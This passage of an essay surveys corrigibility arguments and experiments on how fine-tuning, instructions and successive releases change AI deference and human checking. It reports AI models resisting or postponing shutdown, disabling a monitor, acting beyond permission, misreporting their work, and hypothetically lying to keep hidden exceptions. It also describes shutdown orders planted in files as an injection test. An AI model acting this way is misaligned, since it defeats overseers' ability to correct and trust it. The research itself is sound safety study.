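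Suppose the distortion starts at 10 and each generation adds an error of 1. Without correction, the distortion reaches 20 after ten generations. If each AI system helps to remove half of what it inherited, the distortion falls to 6, then 4, then 3, and settles at 2. Suppose also that a system stops helping once its distortion exceeds 12. Starting from 2, a single new error would have to be more than 11 to push the distortion past that threshold. Christiano therefore thinks of failures as discrete events, and compares AI development to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam.

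In the off-switch game, the robot waits because it can learn from the human's decision, whereas Christiano's agent switches off because its overseer wants it to. His agent is "act-based", meaning that it serves her short-term preferences, including the preference that it remain correctable. To behave this way, it only has to predict that people want a robot to stop when they press the off button and don't want it to lie to them. Christiano expects smarter systems to find such predictions easier. If an agent instead accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it shares with its overseer, a slight difference between its goals and hers could make them adversaries. An agent that defers only to learn her goals faces the problem of fully updated deference.

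Christiano calls the argument informal and qualifies it in two ways. First, some changes that look small would still lead an agent away from corrigibility, so designers have to choose a kind of agent whose likely successors stay corrigible. Second, a system that has learned corrigibility from examples may fail in unfamiliar situations, as any learned behaviour may.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

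Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that corrigibility will emerge from training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences. In *0. CAST* ("corrigibility as singular target"; Harms, 2024), he proposes that developers make corrigibility the AI's only top-level goal.

The AI has only one goal because any other would give it the incentive to resist change that Soares and colleagues described. An AI that wants only to keep its overseers in control can still work on a cure for cancer because they ask it to, and it has no reason of its own to continue when they tell it to stop.

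Harms considers corrigibility nearly unique among useful goals because an AI with this goal does not try to protect it from change. An AI that cares 60% about making paperclips and 40% about making staples will resist anyone who tries to change these proportions. Its goal is stable but not an attractor, because if training produces a slightly different mixture, nothing draws it back towards 60/40. But an almost corrigible AI should help its developers to make it more corrigible, so corrigibility would be an attractor.

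Harms also describes an opposing force. Corrigibility may be "anti-natural", roughly because gaining power and resisting change are useful for almost any other goal, so nearly corrigible systems may learn to become less corrigible. He does not know which force would be stronger.

Potham and Harms (2025) state the claim as a hypothesis in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, but their mechanism differs slightly from the one in Harms's overview. In the overview, the AI lets its creators modify it, which requires people to notice what is wrong. In the joint paper, a corrigible AI may itself find it useful to become better at keeping its overseers in control. To do this, it must judge correctly what would count as an improvement, even though its idea of corrigibility is still slightly wrong.

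### How this basin differs from one in the oversight game

Both arguments use the word "basin", but they describe different kinds of movement:

| | Oversight game | Corrigibility argument |
|---|---|---|
| A point is | a pair of habits, (x, y) | the design of an AI system, including its goals |
| Movement comes from | players who respond to payoffs | developers and the AI, who change the next version |
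| The pull back comes from | the loss L that a lapse risks | the AI's wish for correction and the developers' ability to find faults |
| The basin's size depends on | the cost ratio and the learning rule | which faults leave that wish intact |

Let θ be the design of one version of the AI, and let T be the whole process by which developers, with the AI's help, turn θ into the design of the next version. The claim is that applying T repeatedly leads from a wide range of starting designs to a set of fully corrigible ones.

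A design determines how often the AI asks in every situation, including ones nobody has tested. Two systems may therefore both ask 99% of the time in tests even though T would make one more corrigible and the other less. So we can't tell which basin a design is in from the value of x in familiar conditions.

If the claim is true, it changes the oversight game, because a fully corrigible AI would keep asking even if the human had stopped checking. Her habit of checking should then recover, as it does when a developer freezes an AI's policy with x near 1, and play/trust would no longer be an equilibrium. But T also depends on people, because developers who never read an AI's reports about its own faults cannot act on them.

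The number of steps differs too. Learners in the oversight game can face the same decision thousands of times and recover from many bad outcomes. But developers may release only a few versions of a very capable system, and if one version stops accepting correction, they may be unable to apply T again.

Even a broad basin around corrigibility would only ensure that the AI defers to the overseer with the preferences she currently has. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) points out that those preferences may be distorted. For example, she might refuse to hear arguments against her moral beliefs, or prefer advisers who reinforce them. A good outcome would then require another basin, around the values she ought to have. But if human values had such a basin, an AI that tried to learn them directly would also have room for error, and corrigibility would lose part of its advantage.

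### A million directions of change

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether corrigibility is an attractor. An AI system with a million adjustable parameters can drift in a million directions, and something has to pull it back along every one of them. The deference corner of the oversight game had only two rates to check, and it would have been unstable if either were positive. If each of a million directions independently had a one-in-a-million chance of lacking this pull, the probability that all of them had it would be only 37%. If the chance were one in 10,000, that probability would be practically zero.

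Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the same reasoning would show that no AI system can remain risky, because riskiness would also have to survive drift in a million directions. A long list of conditions is unlikely to hold only if the conditions are independent, and one good argument may cover all of them. Another participant compared this to real valleys. The ground has to rise from a valley floor in infinitely many directions, yet valleys are common because the same geological processes shape all the slopes.

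Byrnes agreed that a single cause could pull an AI back toward corrigibility from every direction, but asked what that cause was. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, reliably reduces an error if developers can express it as a formula. Nobody has such a formula for corrigibility, because a deceptive system can take the same actions as a corrigible one and get the same score. The pull would therefore have to come from the AI itself. The AI would have to understand corrigibility, want it, and know itself well enough to preserve it, and learning could damage all three at once.

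Byrnes gave an example in which a corrigible AI keeps studying its supervisor to serve her better. It realises how much she loves her best friend, and comes to care about the friend too. It then wonders what it would do if she turned against the friend, and resolves to help her with everything except acting against the friend. From then on it is no longer corrigible. If she told it to remove all exceptions, it would keep this one and lie about it.

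Shah saw this as ordinary goal drift, which could happen to an AI with any goal, so he didn't think it was a special reason for pessimism about corrigibility. He also expected more intelligent systems to be better at keeping their goals stable. A toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble its brain will soon press one, but an adult who knows what the buttons do can avoid them. Byrnes answered that a system may become capable enough to be dangerous before it can keep its goals stable.

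Another participant separated the claim that a corrigible system stays corrigible from the claim that a partly corrigible one becomes fully so. Shah's intuition, which concerned the second claim, was that an intelligent agent with a 95% correct definition of corrigibility would help people reach the complete one. Byrnes offered a counterexample, an AI that does whatever its supervisor wants unless doing so would cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. It looks more than 99.9% corrigible because frogs rarely come up, but it would resist any attempt to remove the exception.

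The frog example is a stronger objection than the million directions, because Shah's point about independence doesn't answer it. The basin depends on whether an AI accepts correction *of the fault it has*, and even a fault that rarely shows in behaviour can block its own removal. Byrnes accepted that some definition of "95% corrigible" would make Shah's claim true, and thought finding it would be very useful.

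### What counts as a small change?

Harms later took back part of the basin argument. His overview now links to a November 2025 correction, in which he says the metaphor hides how brittle the process may be.

His correction is about what distance between AI systems means. We can measure it by how much they differ in corrigibility, so that a nearly corrigible system is close to the target, or by how much their parameters differ. The basin argument uses the first measure, but a small training update is small only by the second. It may change corrigibility a lot, and a small gain in corrigibility may require a very different mind.

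Harms imagines a case in which every neural network can become almost corrigible but none can become fully so. On the first map, developers would be near the bottom of the basin. To reach full corrigibility, they would have to abandon neural networks and build an almost entirely new kind of system. Harms's own plan relied on large, deliberate changes between versions, and he now thinks there is a big chance that one of these would take the system out of the basin.

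The same correction reports a mistake that shows how a nearly right definition can fail. Harms had proposed a formal measure of a person's power over what happens. It compared how good outcomes are by the person's values when their actions express those values with how good they are when their actions express other, randomly chosen values. He meant the measure to reward an AI for obedience, but later realised that an AI could also score well by making the world terrible whenever people's actions matched their real values, as they usually do. Potham and Harms had suggested a measure of this kind as a training reward. An AI trained on it might have learned the opposite of corrigibility, although the mistake involved only one subtracted term.

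Harms still considers corrigibility a better target than human values, because a near miss is more likely to be recoverable. A reader of his overview similarly thinks a better metaphor would show a weaker and less reliable, but still important, advantage. This advantage is a reason to prefer corrigibility as a goal, but we can no longer expect small errors to correct themselves on the strength of it.

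### Faults that testing does not reveal

Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher whose arguments helped to change Harms's mind, sets out the remaining difficulty in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025). In *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), an interview by Shapira, he and Harms agree that corrigibility is a good target but disagree about whether developers can reach it by finding and patching faults.

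Gillen compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship that must survive ocean storms after ten years of wear, when the builder can test it only on a lake. The tests soon reveal leaks and drag, which the builder can fix, but most of the difficulty comes from storms and long-term wear, which the tests don't reproduce. A builder who understands storms and rust can allow for them in advance, but one who only fixes visible problems will find nothing left to fix while the ship is still unsafe.

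For AI, the lake stands for a laboratory where the system has little control and has not yet thought much about itself. The ocean stands for the situation after it has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and reconsidered why it acts as it does. In one of Gillen's examples, an AI behaves well by imagining what its overseer would say, but it does this only when it thinks she knows more than it does. As it learns more, it stops consulting the imagined overseer. In another example, an AI defers out of habit until it examines the habit and finds that it doesn't endorse deferring.

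Training makes the problem worse, because developers can usually stop a bad behaviour by training against examples of it without knowing whether they removed the cause. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has 100 faults, of which 80 show up in tests and 20 would appear only after the shift. Each round of testing finds half of the visible faults, and one fix in ten only hides the fault from the tests. After five rounds, visible faults have fallen from 80 to 2.5 and further rounds find almost nothing, but hidden faults have risen from 20 to nearly 28.

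A corrigible AI could help only with faults it can recognise. Gillen argues that before the shift, the AI, like its developers, can only speculate about what the shift will do. After the shift, it may no longer regard the fault as a fault.

### The case for working at the margin

Researchers who work with current machine-learning methods reply, as Gillen himself notes, that every fault they find lowers the risk, even though testing can't prove a system safe. Better interpretability tools, which read what happens inside a neural network, could reveal faults that behaviour does not. Better models of how training affects behaviour in new situations could make fixes more reliable.

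Suppose interpretability exposes half of the 20 hidden faults in the example above. With the same rate of bad fixes, about 19 faults eventually remain instead of 28. If every fix also removes the cause, 10 remain. If each remaining fault independently has a 5% chance of ending the AI's willingness to accept correction, the chance that at least one does so falls from 76% with 28 faults to 40% with 10.

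Gillen accepts that such work helps, but expects the benefit to level off quickly. To decide whether to continue after that, developers need to know how much risk is left, not how much they have removed. His method is to imagine the workings of an AI in detail and list the changes that would pass every test but still alter its goals later. He concludes from this that the iterative path is "near guaranteed to fail".

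That conclusion is much stronger than the evidence for it. Gillen admits that a deliberate search for flaws may turn up many implausible ones, and that limited imagination could also lead him to miss some. The exercise depends on guesses about the internal workings of systems that don't exist yet. Shah's point about independence also applies here. If most hidden faults have a common cause, the risk could be far lower than one would estimate by counting them, or one fix could remove many.

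Another proposal is for developers to make the shift slowly, giving the AI a little more freedom at a time. At each stage they would look for new faults and correct them before going on. Gillen replies that by then the AI may be more capable than its testers and know when they are testing it, so it could pass whether or not it still wanted correction. Training against each new sign of a fault could also remove the sign without correcting the fault. He doubts that reading the AI's written reasoning would solve this, because some faults would not appear there until the AI had a reason to think about them.

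In the discussion of the essay, a commenter asked why an AI couldn't notice such a change while it was happening and report it. Gillen conceded that this could work for gradual changes, such as the fading influence of the imagined overseer. But he expects most changes to be abrupt, since someone who notices that a habit works against them can reject it at once. The commenter pointed out that people often lose religious faith in stages, with time to talk to a pastor about their doubts. Gillen accepted the comparison and agreed that developers, in the pastor's role, might sometimes succeed. Whether gradual deployment can work therefore depends partly on how long an AI remains willing to report its doubts after they begin, and neither side has measurements of that.

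### What would test the claim

Supporters of the basin claim would have to show that AI systems with many different faults, including exceptions like the one for frogs, help people remove those faults. They would also have to show that each new version does better in situations other than those used to find the faults, and that this continues as systems become more capable. Gillen would have to show that faults often survive the best available testing, and that when conditions change, these faults end corrigibility rather than cause minor errors.

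To test part of this, one team could train hidden exceptions into a set of models, some of them also trained for corrigibility. A second team, unaware of the exceptions, would try to find and remove them with each model's help. If the models trained for corrigibility revealed more of their exceptions than the others did, and fewer remained when the models were tested under new conditions, that would be evidence of a pull towards corrigibility. It would be weaker evidence about future systems that can redesign themselves, which concern Gillen most.

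Successful retraining does not show that such a pull exists. In the interview by Shapira, Harms distinguishes a corrigible system from one that people can correct because it is weak. He says GPT-5 won't stop its developers from changing its parameters, because it isn't able to.

Potham and Harms propose tests but report no results. They would train models of about 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters for corrigibility, then check whether it survives further training for capability, whether new instructions from the overseer override older ones, and whether corrigibility erodes over long periods of use. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, recorded an interview with Harms in October 2025. According to the description of the interview, essentially no empirical work had followed from his proposal by then, and nobody had produced a benchmark or a training run. Fine-tuning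 experiments on existing language models measure how far training can shift deference, but to test the basin claim they would also have to measure whether the model helps to restore it.

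## How far does retraining move language models away from deference?

Most experiments that retrain a language model then check whether it still refuses harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. Few check whether it still asks before acting. Refusal differs from deference, because a model may refuse every harmful request and still delete a user's files without asking, or always ask and then carry out a harmful plan that the user approves. Refusal experiments show how easily training can change a model's behavior, but they don't measure x, the probability that the model asks.

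### Random changes and directed training

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) took four models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, and moved the weights in random directions. After each change they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted how many it failed to refuse. The count stayed about the same until the weights had moved a certain distance, then rose almost all at once. They called the region within that distance the model's "safety basin".

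The basin gave little protection against deliberate training. LLaMA2-7B-chat originally failed to refuse 0.2% of 520 harmful requests. That rose to 85.2% after fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) with ten harmful examples, and to 95.4% with 100. When Peng and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones, the rate stayed at 0.2%.

Geometry explains much of why random and directed changes to the weights differ in effect. In a space of seven billion dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically moves the weights only about 0.000012 along any given direction. If that direction is harmful, training that moves the weights directly along it can do the same damage with a step about 84,000 times shorter.

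In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how random and worst-case changes to a model's weights affect its abilities. For Qwen2.5-7B, they found with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left refusal intact at a small step size. But even a short step in the most damaging direction they could find ruined every ability they tested. Fine-tuning on data similar to the original training data did about as little harm as random changes, while a general instruction dataset that differed more from it narrowed the basin, the region of weights in which abilities survive. Ten steps of training on harmful examples destroyed refusal but left other abilities intact. Larger models had wider basins in random directions, but abilities collapsed abruptly in the most damaging direction in every model.

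*AsFT* (2025) defines a safety basin as the range of weight changes within which the share of harmful requests that succeed stays below a threshold. This is not a basin of attraction, because the definition includes no learning rule that would pull a displaced model back. A model halfway to the edge stays there until someone trains it again. The definition also leaves out the supervisor and her habit of checking.

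The size of the safe region depends on how people use the model. Peng and colleagues averaged a model's safety over many random changes to its weights, on a scale where 100 is safest. Removing the standard instructions that accompany every conversation lowered one Mistral model's score from 74 to 21.

### Which way does further training pull?

Further training may favour a return to a model's earlier behaviour, a tendency that *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls elasticity. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The paper's experiments compared versions saved at successive stages of this later training. For every model and dataset tested, training a later version on data from an earlier stage gave a lower training loss than training an earlier version on data from a later stage. Fine-tuning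 against the safety training also quickly returned models to their pretrained behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes this rebound as stronger in more deeply aligned models.

If asking behaves in the same way, a given amount of training would lower x more easily than raise it. That alone would not make pretrained behaviour an attractor, because the weights change only when somebody trains the model. The rebound experiments trained it in the harmful direction, so they show that a model is easily pushed back towards its pretrained behaviour, but not that ordinary training pushes it that way.

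*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found that safety training persisted much more in a setting closer to deference. The agents used tools to work on 144 simulated tasks. In one, a user asks for as much free disk space as possible, and the agent has to infer that it should not delete important files. The lowest safety score goes to an agent that takes risky steps without seeking permission and is likely to cause severe harm.

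Plaut tested 19 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and all of them typically acted at the first opportunity. The four he later retrained, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, had already received safety training from their developers, so training in refusal had not given them a reliable habit of stopping to ask or find out more. Plaut trained these four to prefer safer attempts at the tasks, and then to prefer more helpful ones. On tasks held back from training, 84% of the safety gain survived, compared with models trained only for helpfulness.

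To apply this persistence to the oversight game, suppose safety training had raised x from 5% to 95%. If a round of helpfulness training then preserved 84% of that gain, x would be about 81%. If each later round also removed 16% of the remaining gain, x would fall below 10%, the threshold when the cost ratio r is 0.1, in the 17th round.

Plaut tested only one such round, and the safety score also rewards caution other than asking. The training method may also have helped preserve safe behavior, because it penalized each model for moving far from its safety-trained version. A developer who trains for longer, or with a weaker penalty, might preserve less of it. Still, the result suggests that safe behavior doesn't always disappear as soon as developers train for something else.

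### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original 20% misalignment rate came from eight questions selected after the experiment. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

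Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested for it in 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, using two random seeds, and compared the copies. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned from the insecure code with both seeds. Both models have more than 200 billion parameters, so experiments on small models may understate the risk for large ones.

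Alignment usually fell only after the model had learned most of the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 with no significant loss of alignment, but its alignment then fell sharply. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, developers could have stopped training before the drop and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. Narrow training therefore seems to resemble random changes to the weights, in that it does little damage at first and then a great deal. Models that began better aligned lost more alignment, which fits the elasticity results, although Schreiber and Goldstein caution that these models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

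Stopping training early slightly reduces performance on the task, and this may be unavoidable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset and found no strong runs that fitted the data equally well but were better aligned.

A model's general misalignment rate doesn't show how retraining changed its deference. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same general rate differed greatly in which behaviours had changed. The eight did not include failing to ask permission or resisting shutdown, so a model could score well on all of them and still act without approval.

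### How easily does training undo the damage?

Misalignment looked easy to reverse at first. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, restored alignment with a few hundred harmless training examples. They also found features, or patterns of activity inside the model, that correspond to misaligned characters, and one of these controlled misalignment most strongly. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, adjusted such features one at a time in four open-weight models. This raised the misalignment rate to as much as 62% in aligned models and lowered it almost to normal in misaligned ones.

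These results support Shah's reply to the argument about a million directions of drift, since one cause can govern many behaviours at once. This lets developers repair many behaviours together, but it also means that one bad dataset can damage them all.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether a realigned model behaves like one that was never misaligned. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and at intervals sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. This looked like hysteresis in the developer's favour, as if realignment had made the model resistant to further training on risky advice.

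However, the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. The experiment covers one model and mainly one kind of advice, but it shows that a quick recovery on a short test may result more from the form of the training data than from any lasting change.

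A model may also pass the test while the fault remains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews several attempts at repair, including three methods in practical use that made misalignment rarer but left it to reappear in particular contexts, some of them harmless. Early stopping also had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, under prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour, an early-stopped Qwen3-235B acted much like its fully trained version, but an early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did not. Conversely, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can restore behaviour that an edit to the weights had changed, without reversing the edit.

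In all these experiments, researchers noticed the damage and retrained the model to repair it. The results show that retraining can often reverse the visible effects of earlier retraining, which is useful to a developer who keeps testing. The experiments don't test Christiano's basin argument, or whether ordinary work with a supervisor would repair a damaged model.

### Does a model stop when its operator tells it to?

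Accepting shutdown is part of corrigibility, so tests of it come closer to measuring deference than tests of refusal do. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts a request to stop into a recording of an AI agent at work and tests how a model continues. The paper reports 63,000 such trials on seven models. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. They failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

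Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the agent read. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
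| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, six of the seven models more often failed to stop, although nobody had retrained them. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request but usually obeyed a fake one, so its low failure rate may partly reflect a tendency to obey any text that looks like an order. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) turns the same difficulty into a benchmark of which models accept correction without being exploitable.

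Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of failures came after the check had confirmed the request. In another case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. An unfinished task can therefore interfere with deference even when the operator's authority is clear.

A single round of testing shows how a model behaves now, but not how easily training could change that. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking training examples that would produce one of eight chosen side effects, including resistance to shutdown. They found 6,575 such sets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Of these sets, 72% also had their intended effect on all five models of other sizes that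 they tried, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

Training often increased resistance to shutdown even when that was not the target. Of 64 sampled sets, eight targeted it, but 67% increased it. Ye and colleagues think the training made the model more willing to engage with the test questions, which it had often answered with disclaimers or standard refusals. If so, the model initially scored low partly because it evaded the questions, which doesn't show that it accepted shutdown.

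The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. Because they searched for harmful training sets, their count doesn't show how often ordinary data has such effects. Their results do show that inspecting the data is a weak safeguard. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who read the examples correctly named a behaviour that the set produced, when guessing would have given 50%. A frontier language model scored 86% on the same sets.

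Instructions alone can change how much a model defers to humans. In a coding test in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), models could disable a monitor that might shut them down for cheating. Averaged over three models, they disabled it 73% of the time, but only 1% of the time when told to pursue a version of their goal that accepts updates. The experiment didn't test whether this effect would survive retraining.

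Reflection may be another such disturbance. Gillen's worry about an AI that examines its own habits led to few measurements, but in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) tested two related risk factors, how readily GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reconsider their plans and how unstable their preferences are. Both were higher in GPT-4, the larger model. Because the study covered only two models, both now old, its results are more a reason to repeat the test on current systems than evidence of a trend.

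### From one release to the next

Experiments on small models don't show what happens when a developer builds a successor to a leading product. OpenAI planned to release one recent successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved the launch in September after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

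According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model could continue a task without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. It was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. In the oversight game, this decline would be a downward jump in x.

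NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had also improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. This improvement may help to explain the fall, because an agent that learns to push past obstacles may treat the need for permission as another obstacle. Similarly, Plaut found that the more helpful models were less safe across all his training methods, although some attempts in the training data scored well on both helpfulness and safety by gathering information and then offering the user clear options. OpenAI has not established the cause of the regression and plans to investigate it.

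The same tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done. Misreporting would also raise the cost ratio, because a supervisor who relies on an agent's reports catches fewer harmful actions when those reports are wrong. None of these accounts gives figures for either change, so they don't show whether an attentive supervisor could have restored the habit of asking.

OpenAI found the problem before release, so no user had to adapt to the new model. But Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a dataset meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which came to light only after deployment. Anthropic used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8. Developers can therefore correct a bad change in the next version, but until they do, only users are in a position to catch the system's mistakes.

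## Do human overseers keep checking?

Overseers can catch an AI system's mistakes only if they keep checking, and they have less reason to check when the system is reliable. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and each takes 30 seconds to read. An overseer reads for a little over eight hours, on average, to find one harmful request. If a better system cuts the rate to one in 10,000, she reads for 83 hours. In the oversight game, this improvement cuts L to a tenth of its old value and leaves c_h unchanged.

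She may be right to check less, but rare harms are hard to learn about, and she also gets less practice at recognising them. The share q of harmful proposals that she catches when she checks may therefore fall along with y. As with drift, the record of approvals can look perfect even as q falls.

### Skill and delegation

Huang and Vishnoi's model of skill and delegation shows how a loss of practice can become permanent. Let s be a person's skill and a the AI system's skill, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let p be the share of tasks she delegates. Then:

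ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the skill equation, practice helps less as she nears perfection, and Δ sets how fast she forgets when she doesn't practice. In the second equation, (1 − s)² and (1 − a)² are the shortfalls of her own work and the AI system's, and κ sets how fast she responds to the difference between them.

If p were fixed, her skill would settle at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). When p responds to her results, the two attractors are full skill with no delegation and no skill with total delegation. Between them is a saddle, where her skill equals the AI system's and practice exactly offsets forgetting:

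s = a, p = (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δa)

With Δ = 2, this formula gives the earlier thresholds of a third and 11% for a person who starts out as skilled as the AI system. They understate what a better system does to any one person, because the saddle moves to a higher skill as well. Numerical integration of the basin boundary, with Δ = 2 and Huang and Vishnoi's default κ of 3, gives the share of tasks a person can delegate at the start without ending up at the low-skill attractor:

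| Starting skill | AI skill 0.5 | AI skill 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7% | under 1% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 11% |

Huang and Vishnoi prove that a more skilful AI system never raises the threshold for any starting skill. They also prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the system eventually does worse than she would have without it, even if delegation improved her results at first. This gap shrinks to nothing in the high-skill basin but is permanent in the low-skill basin.

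That second theorem depends on the model's optimistic assumption that anyone who works alone eventually becomes perfect. The permanent gap can also be small. With an AI skill of 0.8, total delegation leaves a loss of 0.04, compared with 0.25 for unaided work by someone with a skill of 0.5. A person who only needs the finished work might accept that loss. An overseer should be more reluctant to delegate, because she needs her own skill to notice when the system is wrong.

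The model is not calibrated to overseers. Its learners receive feedback on every result, whereas a supervisor who approves a harmful request may never hear about it. But careful checking may count as practice. In a variant where people learn from the AI system's output at a rate β, the low-skill attractor rises to βa/(β + Δ), where a is the AI's skill. With β and Δ both at 2 and a at 0.8, an overseer would keep a skill of 0.4. Approving output without studying it would not bring this benefit.

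### Checking as a deterrent

Loss of skill is not the only reason checking may decline. When checking works by deterring bad behaviour, its success makes it look unnecessary. Bashir and colleagues study this in their model of users and developers, who meet for ten rounds at a time. A user can adopt the product and never check it, or never adopt it. She can also check every round and stop using the product once she finds it unsafe. Two further strategies check less often after three good rounds in a row or three bad ones, looking in only a quarter of the later rounds. With a cost of 0.5 per check, a benefit of 4 from a safe product and a loss of 0.8 from an unsafe one, users earn the following per round:

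| User's strategy | Developer is safe | Developer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt, never check | 4.00 | −0.80 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Check every round | 3.50 | −0.58 |
| Check less after three good rounds | 3.76 | −0.58 |
| Check less after three bad rounds | 3.50 | −0.32 |

A developer earns 4 per round from a user who adopts, and safety costs 0.5. An unsafe developer saves that cost but pays a penalty of 0.1, and a user who checks leaves after the first of ten rounds. With these payoffs, safety is worthwhile for the developer if more than about 11% of users check.

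A few users who check could protect everyone, but they don't keep checking. Once developers are safe, users who never check earn 4.00, while those who check earn at most 3.76. In an infinite population under replicator dynamics, this small disadvantage eventually pushes the share of checkers below 11%, and unsafe products become profitable again. Bashir and colleagues prove that no state in which every user checks is stable. In the safe state that is an attractor, users adopt without checking, so it needs a penalty larger than the cost of safety. Checking can still help a population reach that state.

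Their simulations of the infinite population used the penalty of 0.1, well below the cost of safety. At low checking costs, developers moved to safe products, but the stability result implies that this can last only if checking is free. At a cost of 0.5 per check, vigilance and safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and most users eventually stopped adopting the products.

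Checking survives better in finite populations. Bashir and colleagues simulated 100 users and 100 developers who copy more successful peers, with some randomness. When each check lowers a user's payoff by 0.2 or less, the two strategies that check less after a run of good or bad rounds become dominant. Copying is barely sensitive to such small payoff differences, so chance can sustain checking for a long time even though it slightly lowers payoffs. For example, when each check lowers the payoff by 0.2, a user who checks until she trusts a safe developer gets a payoff 0.095 lower than one who never checks. If the two compare results, she copies the other with a probability of 50.2%, and the other would copy her with a probability of 49.8%.

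Experimentation has a similar effect. In a third version, users and developers learn by trial and error and occasionally pick a strategy at random. When 1% of choices were random, safe development collapsed once the cost of a check reached 2. When 10% were random, 56% of developers were still safe at that cost. Three of the five user strategies involve checking, so at the 10% rate about 6% of users check by chance, more than half of the 11% needed. Faster learning had the opposite effect because users gave up checking sooner.

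Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, remove the penalty, so only bad publicity deters unsafe developers. Users no longer inspect products themselves. They can pay for a news source that judges developers correctly 90% of the time, follow a free one that is no better than chance, or ignore both and either always or never adopt.

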